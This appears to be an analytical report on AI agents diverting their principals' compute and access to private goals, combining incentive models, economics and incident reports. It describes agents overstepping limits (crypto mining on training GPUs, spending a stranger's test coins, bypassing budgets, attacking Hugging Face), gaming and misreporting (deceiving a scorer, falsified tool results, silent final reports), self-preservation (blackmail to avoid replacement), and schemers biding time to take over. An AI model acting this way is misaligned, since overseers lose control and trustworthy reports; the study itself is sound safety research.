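The 500 has to include something besides more nights of the same diversion. Suppose the chance of detection is 5% a night, and the agent's only use for its access is to divert a little capacity each night. If it does so every night, it lasts 20 nights on average and gains 200, whereas if it never does, it keeps its access but gains nothing. It should therefore start on the first night, even though 5% is well above the threshold. The risk of losing trust holds the agent back only if it expects something better from its access later, or values the job itself or its rewards.

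The agent might be waiting for authority to release large payments without approval. It could work well for months or years while it waited, and its record might look exactly like that of an agent with no goals of its own. If the opportunity came and was worth 600 to the agent, the agent would take it even if detection were certain, because the access it would lose is worth only 500 to it. Good work builds the trust that makes such an opportunity possible, so a long record of good work isn't strong evidence that the agent has no goals of its own.

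The agent also has less reason to behave when it has less to lose. If the firm plans to replace it next month regardless of what it does, its remaining access might be worth only 40. It would then accept up to a 25% chance of detection for the same gain of 10.

Wanting to keep the director's trust would deter the agent only from behaviour it thinks she might discover. She can't easily tell whether it compared every invoice line, so its risk of being caught skipping some may be well under 2%. Searching her mailbox, though, may leave a log entry. The agent might therefore skip lines but leave her mailbox alone. To benefit from skipping lines, it would also need a private use for the saved tokens that was just as hard to notice.

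### Goals that need few resources

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy might have little reason to divert capacity. If five units are enough, a sixth has no value to it. A common reply is that an agent can rarely be certain it has succeeded, so it can always use more capacity to check.

Suppose the invoice agent values the survival of its notes at 100. Without a backup, it has a 10% chance of losing them, and each backup divides that chance by ten. The first backup is worth 9 to the agent, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If a backup takes as much capacity as checking an invoice, and checking an invoice is worth 0.5 to the agent, it makes two backups and goes back to work. If checking invoices is worth nothing to it, it keeps making backups until it runs out of capacity. So an agent with an easily satisfied goal diverts little capacity only if it also values the work or gets something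 for doing it.

Designers could try to build agents that stop once a result is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, doubt that it alone would make a powerful agent safe, because the agent could reach a good-enough result by building another powerful agent that pursues that result without limit.

Other goals are complete once the task is done. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its mind, the milk would arrive later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't count this delay, because only the final state matters there.

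If an agent's private goal ended with each night's run, the agent would have no reason to save money or build up trust, so it would not scheme over the long term. But it would also have nothing to lose from being caught the next day, which removes a reason to behave well. In the trust example, its loss would be zero instead of 500, so it would divert capacity however likely detection was, as long as nobody could stop it before morning.

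The resource at hand doesn't help with every goal. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models that preferred certain questions to others could use tokens to satisfy that preference, but they had no use for the authority to pay suppliers unless they could buy more tokens with it. Money is useful for many goals because people exchange it for many things, so an agent that can't buy anything gains little from having it.

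### An agent that wants only to finish the job

Even an agent with no goal beyond its task can use too many resources. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks to pursue the goal its designers gave it. Turner and colleagues recall a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

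The accounts department could have a milder version of this problem. If the invoice agent's only goal is to catch every overcharge, and the firm pays for the compute, it might spend $40 on computing to recover $5. It might use up tokens that the bank reconciliation agent needed, or read private mailboxes to find out whether a buyer had agreed to a surcharge. It would still have a reason to work efficiently, but it would use whatever it saved for more checking. This agent isn't shirking, because it withholds nothing from its task, but it may exceed its permissions. The opportunity cost falls on the firm, whose other work gets fewer resources. If the director instead asked for the largest recovery after computing costs, and the agent had exactly that goal, it would not pursue the $5 overcharge.

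## Telling diversion apart from idleness, error, cheating and sabotage

An invoice agent might open a manager's mailbox to check whether a buyer had agreed to a surcharge, or to find out whether the firm planned to replace the agent. The access log would look the same in both cases, but the finance director would still want to know the reason, because a clearer rule would probably stop an agent that was overdoing its job, while an agent with a goal of its own might look for another way to pursue it.

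An agent diverts capacity when three conditions hold:

1. It uses capacity that its principal provides.
2. The principal has not authorized that use.
3. The use serves an end other than the principal's.

Leaving tokens idle isn't diversion, because the agent uses nothing. Using free time that the principal has granted isn't diversion either. An agent that reads a forbidden mailbox to catch an overcharge breaks a rule, perhaps a serious one, but does so to get the firm's work done.

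The condition about the agent's purpose is usually the hardest to check. A log can show what the agent used, and a written policy can show whether it had permission, but neither shows what the agent was trying to achieve.

### Related kinds of misconduct

Political scientists have sorted the misconduct of human officials in a similar way. In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) examined how American federal, state and local bureaucrats allocate their efforts. They separate leisure-shirking, where officials hold back because they would rather not work, from dissent-shirking, where they hold back because they object to the policy. In sabotage, officials actively work against the policy. The book doesn't suggest that most officials do any of these things, and a reviewer in the *American Political Science Review* noted that it portrays bureaucrats as committed and hard workers.

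An agent can divert capacity without disliking its job or objecting to it. Agent O, for instance, gave most of its capacity to its principal's work. The table compares diversion with the behaviours most similar to it.

| Conduct | What the invoice agent might do | Is it diversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure-shirking | Skip invoice lines and leave the saved tokens unused | No |
| Dissent-shirking | Put little work into reminder letters because it objects to pressing late payers | Only if it uses the saved capacity for another end |
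| Sabotage | Spend tokens on making the firm overpay | Yes, but the damage is the aim |
| Deliberate underperformance | Hide how quickly it can match invoices | Only if it uses the spare tokens for another end |
| Gaming a score | Mark unread invoices as checked because the firm counts the marks | Depends on why it wants the score |
| Honest waste | Reread the same contract forty times without noticing | No |
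| Error about permission | Open a mailbox for the firm's work, believing that it may | No |

Sabotage meets all three conditions, but it isn't a problem of opportunity cost. A separate allowance could stop agent O from diverting anything else, but a saboteur would use the allowance to do more damage.

The nearest experimental match to dissent-shirking is Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did worse work for harmful causes.

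Deliberate underperformance can make diversion possible. Suppose the invoice agent can check an invoice properly with 6,000 tokens but lets the director believe that it needs 10,000. With 800 invoices a night, it gains 3.2 million tokens of slack, meaning capacity beyond what the task needs. If it leaves them unused, the firm has paid for idleness, but if it uses them for its own searches, it has diverted them, even though it checked every invoice properly.

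Concealment doesn't tell us which of these has happened, because an agent that rests, one that fails and one that diverts capacity all have something to hide. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the most common failures in deployed models are simple deceptions such as pretending to have finished a task. A model that does this could have been idle, or it may have tried and failed. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. This measure is useful, but it doesn't separate resting, failing and diverting capacity. Special training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests.

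Gaming is harder to classify. *CheatBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat, starts from the observation that high rewards don't always go with the outcomes people intended. A firm that counts check marks is using them as a proxy for correct payments. An agent that produces marks without reading invoices doesn't serve that aim, but the firm did choose the measure and can, at least in principle, remove the problem by choosing a better one. An agent would have a goal of its own in a stronger sense if it kept trying to collect marks after the director had told it that they no longer counted.

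### ROME and the cryptocurrency

The developers of ROME, an AI agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese retail company Alibaba, reported the recent incident that most resembles diversion. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations.

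The developers first suspected a badly configured system or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the strange traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself. The developers concluded that it had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which was neither requested in any prompt nor required by the assigned tasks.

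This evidence supports the conditions about capacity and authorization fairly well, though it all comes from the developers. Their account omits how much the agent mined, how much computing it used, the raw logs and the agent's reasoning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* repeats the account but mentions no check by anyone outside the team.

The agent's purpose is much less clear. Live Science denies that ROME consciously chose to mine, and says that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, led it to mining as a way to get a high score. But it is hard to see how mining would raise a score on tasks that didn't need it. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under this kind of training. If mining was instrumental, it was a means to something, but they don't say what. Live Science says the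 trigger is unclear, and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about mining.

An agent that wanted resources for later would have a good reason to mine, since it could save coins but not GPU time. But it would need access to the coins afterwards, and the developers don't say where the coins went. An agent that had learned a mining routine from its training data, and sent the coins to whatever address came with it, could have set off the same alerts without wanting money.

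It is also unclear whether the agent gave up anything by mining. The developers bore an opportunity cost, because mining took computing power away from their training, but they don't report that the agent did its own tasks less well in the episodes in which it mined. If it did them just as well, the case would show unauthorized use of a principal's resources, but not an agent that neglects its work for something it prefers.

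### Fifteen requests outside the budget

A much smaller incident is better documented. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve another AI model. Each agent had a budget, usually $500, for training the model, testing it and generating training examples. The researchers paid for the agent's own reasoning separately. Early in one run, Claude Opus 5 discovered that it could send requests through the account meant for its own reasoning, and it tried this with about 14 models. It checked its budget before and after each request and found no change.

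A second AI agent, which was monitoring the run, reported the requests. The researchers then stopped the run and excluded it from their results. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06, or about 0.01% of a $500 budget.

Opus 5 clearly used capacity, and it broke the rules of the experiment. Its requests bypassed the budget, and the experiment allowed only Opus 5 itself as a source of training examples. But Meng and colleagues don't establish what the requests were for. The obvious guess is that the agent wanted free tokens or extra models to help it generate training examples for the job it had been doing, but either could have helped with almost any other goal too.

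Opus 5 may not have needed the money. In its five ordinary runs on the same kind of task, it spent $1,910 of the $2,500 available, so an extra dollar would probably have been worth little to it by the end. But an agent that has just started can't know this. Opus 5 might also have cared more about access to other models than about the cost. Stopping the run early was sensible, but it means we can't see what the agent would have done with a free supply of tokens.

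### Test Ethereum

In June 2026 a research model at OpenAI spent somebody else's test cryptocurrency, as Dent reported in *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum To Finish A Coding Task* (2026). The coins had no market value and came from Sepolia, a network where developers test software for the Ethereum blockchain.

The model's assignment was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, this included replacing placeholder addresses with working programs on the Sepolia test network. OpenAI had given the model permission to put programs on the network, but no funds to pay the fee for doing so. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model first tried to get free test coins. When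 that failed, it checked 362 addresses, chose an account with enough coins and used it to pay the fee.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes reasoning in which the model considers whether using the funds is ethical, then decides that they are "effectively abandoned" and the coins valueless. The model's final report mentioned neither the account nor the spending. OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, almost three months later, while reviewing earlier activity.

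The model took a stranger's coins and used them for the benefit of its principal, OpenAI. That was wrong, but it wasn't diversion, because the coins didn't belong to OpenAI and the fee paid for exactly what OpenAI had asked for.

The model's silence in its final report doesn't establish a private motive, because a model that had used a doubtful method to finish its assignment would have the same reason to keep quiet. It may also have left out what it considered unimportant. At most, the omission suggests that the model knew its principal might object. The Paypers also notes that the model moved no coins to another wallet. This is only weak evidence for the innocent reading, because according to Protos the account held just enough for the task, and the model would have had little reason to save worthless coins.

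Several other incidents at OpenAI follow the same pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used other people's access keys without permission while looking for a company's earnings. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In another case, agents shared files through a public website although their task required them to keep everything local. OpenAI says that a model built for long tasks tends to take unwanted actions without permission "in pursuit of the user's goal". These agents broke rules, but by OpenAI's account they were pursuing a goal that somebody had given them.

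One of the six incidents is harder to classify. A model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. Disregarding those constraints could help the model with an assigned task or with anything else.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an action was unauthorized. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol on breaking into a simulated network, the model took two actions outside that network. OpenAI reports that the model was still trying to complete the exercise, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. The institute had a boundary in mind, but may be partly at fault for how it communicated it.

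### The message board

The largest incident involved about 1,200 agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

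By mistake, many of the agents had exercises with no solution. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained this way. So they looked for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. METR thinks this mattered more to them than stealing answers, since many were already confident that their exercises were impossible.

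Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, while the models were trying to pass. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI discusses this as reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a score, and adds that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse.

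The desire to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they realized that joining was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI had not asked them to help each other. To that extent, they used OpenAI's capacity for a goal it had not set, somewhat as Fable 5 gave up points for another agent's safety in Malenfant's game.

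But many of these volunteers had little to lose. The agents that organized the experiments often sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it would lose no "scoring value", because the agent had already seen its flag in a way that the agents thought would disqualify it. The recruiter was arguing that the agent's opportunity cost was zero.

Suppose an agent values its own pass at 100 and a pass for any other agent at 1. If it has a 50% chance of passing, it gives up an expected value of 50 by ruining its own run, so it should volunteer only if it expects to help more than 50 others. If its chance is 1%, it gives up only 1, and helping two others is enough. Even a faint concern for other agents could produce volunteers among those that expected to fail. Volunteering would be much stronger evidence if it came from an agent with a solvable exercise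 and most of its budget left.

METR's conclusions about motive depend largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Such reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an action, but the agents probably weren't staging it, because they planned in it to falsify the record of their actions and seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their thoughts. Their behaviour also fits METR's interpretation, since their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer. However, many of their runs ended at about the same time, which would have reduced activity anyway.

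The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to the report's conclusions was removed except where noted. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

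### Incidents that nobody would notice

Most of these agents were apparently trying to complete a task or earn a score that somebody had given them. We should expect this if agents rarely have goals of their own. But we might see much the same thing even if they often had such goals, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task usually hands in the result, and somebody may ask how the agent produced it.

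Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in his newsletter, thezvi, about models that escaped their test environments and then reported finishing their tasks. He calls this "seemingly" great news, since models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out.

The bias could be large. Suppose agents use capacity without authorization 100 times for their assigned tasks and 20 times for private ends. If overseers discover 60% of the uses for tasks but only 5% of the private ones, they will record 60 uses for tasks and one private use. Someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that under 2% of unauthorized uses were private, when the true figure was 17%. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. ITPro quotes a similar warning from OpenAI that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

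### What a better record would contain

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the exact instructions the agent received. Without them, a breach is hard to distinguish from a misunderstanding, as in the UK tests. The investigator would also need to know where the capacity went and who could use the proceeds. For ROME, that means knowing which address received the coins and whether it appeared anywhere in the training data.

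The state of the assigned task also matters. An agent that takes extra resources when its task is impossible may just be trying to pass any way it can. But the task is a poor explanation for the agent's behavior if it neglects a task it could have finished, or keeps taking resources after finishing.

The agent's own transcript may not be enough. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded results of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all in small tests. ROME's developers had a firewall that kept separate records, and the services in *RSIGym* logged costs independently of the agent's reports.

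Even a complete record shows only what happened under one set of conditions, so an investigator can learn more by running the agent again with something changed. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will watch it closely. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knows that they would object. The post also asks how far the model would go to claim success.

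Those experiments would reveal more about the model's knowledge and its motivation to pass than about whether it has any other goal. To help find out whether an agent like ROME has another goal, the investigator could guarantee it full marks on the task from the start, or arrange for the mining to earn nothing that the agent could use.

| Why the agent mines | If full marks are certain | If mining earns it nothing |
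|---|---|---|
| It thinks mining will raise its score | Stops | Continues |
| It repeats a habit from training | Continues | Continues |
| It wants money for its own ends | Continues | Stops |

The agent would have to understand the new conditions and believe them, and investigators can never be certain that it does, because it may suspect a test. An agent that hoped to raise its score by earning money would stop in both cases. If the behaviour is a habit, the best evidence might come from the agent's training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it.

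All such experiments require access to the model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

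## Whether pay, replacement and market prices can limit diversion

If the wholesaler's finance director suspected that her invoice agent was diverting capacity, she could offer it a bonus for careful work. A clerk might spend the bonus on a holiday, but an agent that never tires would want it only to pursue a goal of its own, quite possibly the one it was already diverting capacity to.

### Paying for careful work

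In the month-end example, careless work freed capacity worth $30 to the agent, and the firm had to pay an average of $60 in bonuses to make careful work the better choice for it. If the agent spends its bonuses on the goal it was already pursuing, that goal gets twice as much as it did from careless work. Similarly, the grant of about 11 units that stopped agent O from diverting 10 would leave it with slightly more for its private use than diversion did.

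The bonus can still be a good deal for the firm. Careful work adds $500 to the average value of a close, so the firm gains $440 after bonuses, while the agent's goal gets an extra $30. Paying would be a mistake only if each extra dollar that went to the goal did the firm more than about $15 of damage. Writing metaphors wouldn't do that much damage, but a few dollars of compute spent looking for a way into the payment system might.

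The firm could make the payment safer by choosing its form. The agent can save money until it finds a use for it, whereas an hour of computing in a closed environment, with no access to the company's systems, can do little harm and expires if unused. But an agent that wants something outside that environment has little reason to work for that hour, so the safest kinds of pay are likely to motivate a troublesome agent least.

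There is also little evidence so far that promised rewards motivate AI agents. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, promising rewards made no detectable difference to the quality of the work.

### Bargaining with a misaligned system

Some AI safety researchers have proposed larger bargains. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* begins with a scenario in which a model called CoCo-Q is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with people's. It never tries to take over because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught, and its developers never learn about its goals. In December 2028 they deploy a more capable misaligned model, CoCo-R, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the deployment by revealing the problem early and getting more useful safety work out of CoCo-Q.

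In this proposal, an early schemer is an AI that conspires against people but has no reasonable chance of taking over. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a summary by one of the proposal's authors, concedes that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal, whereas an early schemer might not have a better option. The opportunity cost of cooperating therefore rises with the agent's power. If success is worth 10,000 to an agent, confessing gives up an expected value of 100 when its chance of success is 1%, and 3,000 when its chance is 30%.

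A confession may also be hard to verify. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* on the Alignment Forum points out that an AI might be unable to give compelling evidence that it is misaligned, and suggests paying something for an admission and more for good evidence. This seems wise, because if an admission alone earned full payment, an agent with no hidden goals could invent one to collect it.

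The agent also has to believe that the firm will pay. According to Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, AIs are in a very vulnerable position when they try to work out what is true, because humans have so much control. The finance director could show her agent a signed contract and a letter from a notary, but the agent might be unable to check that the notary exists. Even an honest promise may be worth little. One objection in the discussion of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* is that no AI company can come close to guaranteeing how people will treat its models in the long term, so such promises might damage human credibility.

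*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends looking first at deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. Such deals would suit nightly diversion quite well, since the wholesaler could give its agent extra tokens each morning for the previous night's work. They suit confession less well, because a morning's tokens won't compensate an agent that may lose its whole future by admitting to a hidden goal.

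Another objection is that the agent might use its earnings against people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this risk for "A-corps", corporations through which AIs could hold assets. An A-corp might help an AI collect resources it would otherwise struggle to get, and so hasten a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has behaved well turns against people once it is powerful enough. The paper's reply is that sophisticated misaligned agents would want resources anyway and acquire them in less visible ways. By contrast, the law could confiscate a corporation's assets.

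The reply works if legitimate income replaces hidden income instead of adding to it, so pay works best on agents whose goals are easy to satisfy. Agent O's private use has diminishing returns, so after a grant of 11 units it has no reason to divert anything. But the version of O that mined cryptocurrency at a constant 0.158 per unit would take the 11 units and keep diverting as much as before.

### The threat of replacement

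A firm can also threaten to replace an agent. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this threat in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984) to explain why firms might pay more than they need to fill a job. If a dismissed worker could immediately get an identical job at the same wage, he would lose nothing by being dismissed. A firm that pays extra gives its workers something to lose. Other firms have the same reason to pay extra, so wages rise everywhere and firms hire fewer people. Because of the resulting unemployment, a dismissed worker loses wages while he looks for another job. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage.

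The condition for honest work takes a few symbols. Let w be pay per night, u what the worker would get per night without the job, and k the gain from shirking for a night. Each night the firm has a chance d of catching a shirker, and the job has a chance s of ending for some other reason. If we ignore impatience, the job is worth the worker's nightly advantage over unemployment divided by s, since it lasts 1/s nights on average. Losing it has to hurt enough that d times the loss is at least k. This gives

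- if k is an effort cost: w ≥ u + k + sk/d
- if k is an opportunity cost: w ≥ u + sk/d

The second version, which adapts Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to diversion, has no separate k because the agent needs no compensation for the work itself.

In the trust example, a night of diversion was worth 10 to the invoice agent and its access was worth 500, so a 2% chance of detection was just enough to deter it. Suppose the agent gets nothing after dismissal and its job has a 1% chance of ending each night anyway. By the formula, it then needs pay of 0.01 × 10/0.02 = 5 a night, which adds up to 500 over the 100 nights the job lasts on average. A worker with an effort cost of 10 a night would need 15.

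Frequent upgrades make this much more expensive. If the firm replaces its model about every 30 nights regardless of how well it works, the required pay rises to about 16.7 a night, more than the diversion is worth to the agent. A firm that wants to use the threat of replacement therefore has some reason to keep good agents in service longer, even if newer models are available.

The value of u depends on who or what replaces the agent. Suppose the director dismisses the invoice agent and starts another copy of the same model. If all copies of the model share the agent's goal, the new copy will pursue it with the same access, so the dismissal will not set the goal back. Dismissal is a stronger threat if the replacement is a model with different goals. It would be stronger still if one detected diversion led every customer to stop using the model, though copies that shared a goal would then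 have a reason to hide each other's misconduct.

An agent that cares about its own run has more to lose from being replaced, but caring could also give it a reason to resist replacement. In the simulations that Rauba and colleagues cite, some models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Threatening dismissal is safest when the agent has something to lose by misbehaving and cannot prevent its dismissal.

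### How market prices affect diversion

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter asks whether markets could restrain diversion even if owners can't. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the views in the paper are his own.

His economy has a very large number of identical firms, each with AI capacity A. The agent at each firm puts b units into a task that the owner hasn't authorized and leaves a = A − b for useful work. The owner can't reverse this split, and then hires workers to go with whatever useful capacity is left. The agent chooses b to maximize

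m(X)Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit, which rises with useful capacity. X is total diversion in the economy, and m(X) is the fraction of profits that owners can expect to keep. The log term is what the agent gets from the unauthorized task. A larger ψ means the agent cares more about this task relative to profit, and a smaller b₀ means the returns to the task diminish faster.

The agent has no effort cost. Pinter calls the log term a "proxy score", such as the credit a coding agent gets for passing tests without delivering the software its owner wanted. But the mathematics would be the same for any private goal with these diminishing returns.

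To find the best split, suppose the agent moves one more unit from useful work to the unauthorized task. Expected profit falls by m(X)Π′(A − b), where Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The log term rises by its derivative, ψ/(b₀ + b). The agent keeps moving capacity until the loss equals the gain:

m(X)Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the opportunity cost of diversion, and the right side is the opportunity cost of working. The equation is the earlier condition B′ = c′ + v′ with c′ = 0. If even the first diverted unit is worth no more to the agent than the profit that unit would have earned, the agent diverts nothing, even though it has a goal of its own.

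Prices affect diversion through Π′. When agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. Because the supply of labour is fixed, wages fall until everybody has a job. Useful AI capacity is then scarcer and the workers who complement it are cheaper, so an extra unit of that capacity earns more profit. This draws agents back to useful work. Pinter calls the effect price discipline.

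In his main illustration, output is proportional to labour to the power 0.4 and useful AI capacity to the power 0.2. Halving useful capacity would raise the profit from another unit of capacity by 59% if the wage stayed the same. But the wage falls by 13%, which brings the rise to 74%. Most of the restraint therefore comes from diminishing returns inside each firm, and the rest comes from the fall in wages. A single invoice agent that diverts while the others work can't move wages, so the labour market does nothing to stop it.

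### Why the bad outcome can sustain itself

Diversion in Pinter's model can also cause a loss that all firms share, for example when an agent's unauthorized actions damage systems outside its own firm. The chance of this loss, q = 1 − e^(−ξX), rises with total diversion X. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of output, so the expected fraction they keep is m = 1 − q + ρq.

The loss reduces profits but not the agent's proxy score. For example, a coding agent can get credit for a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from its software. When agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, they expect little profit to survive, so useful work is worth less to them and they divert more.

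Pinter illustrates this with A = 1, b₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01, and with output equal to 1 if nobody diverts anything. Once wages have adjusted, the agent's condition becomes

0.2m(1 − b)^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + b)

If there were no common loss, m would be 1 and the only solution would be b = 0.014, so agents would divert 1.4% of their capacity. With the common loss, m depends on b, and the equation has three solutions. One is b = 0.030, where people expect to keep 86% of output and both sides of the equation equal about 0.176. The other figures in the table also follow from Pinter's parameters.

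| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any common loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Expected output people keep | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.015 |

The agents in all three columns differ only in how much diversion they expect. If they expected 30% and kept revising that figure based on the diversion it would cause, they would end up at 3%, whereas starting at 40% would lead them to 87%. Pinter uses this procedure to show that the middle outcome is unstable, but he doesn't claim that real economies adjust this way.

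Even in the good outcome, the feedback more than doubles diversion, from 1.4% to 3%. Several equilibria exist when ψ, which measures how much the agents care about the unauthorized task, is between about 0.0167 and 0.0272. Above that range, only a high-diversion equilibrium remains.

Whether this feedback exists depends on the agent's goal. Pinter shows that it disappears if a common loss reduces the agent's reward by the same proportion as profits. An agent that wanted compute for a long project might want to avoid an economic collapse as much as its owner did, but an agent that wanted only to pass tonight's test would not.

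### Investment, verification and common control

Pinter finds that firms may buy too much AI. Each owner treats wages and the common risk as fixed, but when all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. More diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which hurts people directly and weakens the agents' incentive to work. In one example, the last unit of capacity has a social benefit of 0.141 and a cost of 0.200, and people would be best off with about 14% less capacity.

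The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors, such as software and consumer devices. Extra capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which can draw the other sector's agents back to work. In Pinter's example, agents in the first sector divert 61% of their capacity and those in the second only 0.25%. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and raises human welfare. A small tax on AI capacity therefore helps in the first sector but does harm in the second. The reversal disappears if buyers can substitute one product for the other easily enough.

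In another extension, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ. Verification reduces diversion, but owners don't necessarily buy too little of it. If every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. Without the common risk, people would gain from slightly less verification than owners choose. But when diversion adds to the common risk, shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, provided the feedback isn't too strong. Useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller stock of AI.

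The model also allows one controller to direct the agents at many firms, as an external AI provider might. Unlike a single agent, a large controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bill, which makes diversion more attractive, but also puts their income at risk, which makes it less attractive. With Pinter's parameters and no common loss, one controller in charge of every firm would divert 7.9% of capacity, compared with 1.4% for independent agents. With the common loss from the table, the same controller would divert nothing, because it would bear the whole fall in profits. This result requires the controller to care about those profits, and one that didn't could do far more damage than a single agent.

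Other changes affect the results less. If owners hire workers before the agents split their capacity, the possible levels of diversion stay the same, but owners earn less. Automation can reduce diversion by making useful work more rewarding. In one example, cutting labour's share of tasks from 65% to 55% lowers diversion from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, and lowers wages by 11%. In a version with saving, a disaster leaves people with less money to spend on AI, so diversion and the risk of another disaster fall until people have rebuilt what they lost. If the returns to the unauthorized task diminish more slowly, agents divert more.

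### How much weight the model can bear

Market prices limit diversion only to the extent that the agent cares about profit. In the example without a common loss, an agent that cared a tenth as much about profit as Pinter assumes would divert 53% of its capacity instead of 1.4%. One that didn't care at all would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might value the firm's revenue because it funds the agent's compute budget. That budget would be a form of pay, and like other pay, it could also be used for the agent's private goal.

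The production function also limits diversion because it makes the last unit of useful capacity infinitely valuable, so an agent that cares even slightly about profit never diverts everything. Real firms may lack this safeguard. The wholesaler, for example, could lose its entire invoice-checking operation and stay in business.

Owners in the basic model know what their agent wants but can't change its reward rule, write a bonus contract or forbid the unauthorized task. The verification extension relaxes these limits, though real owners would have other options. The firms are also identical, so none can gain an advantage by using a more diligent agent, and Pinter leaves competition between AI providers for later work. If customers could tell which models divert less, switching between providers might limit diversion more than wages do.

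To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, three times each to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Under their central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each set of estimates leads to a single equilibrium, and the common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

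The models supplied the amount of diversion without common risk, so the low results mostly repeat that input, as Pinter acknowledges, and are not measurements. The models' agreement is weak evidence, since all four may have been trained on similar texts. The bad cases are less reassuring, with two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed implying common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found that combining values from within the ranges in one response could produce three equilibria. He suggests estimating the model next with data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

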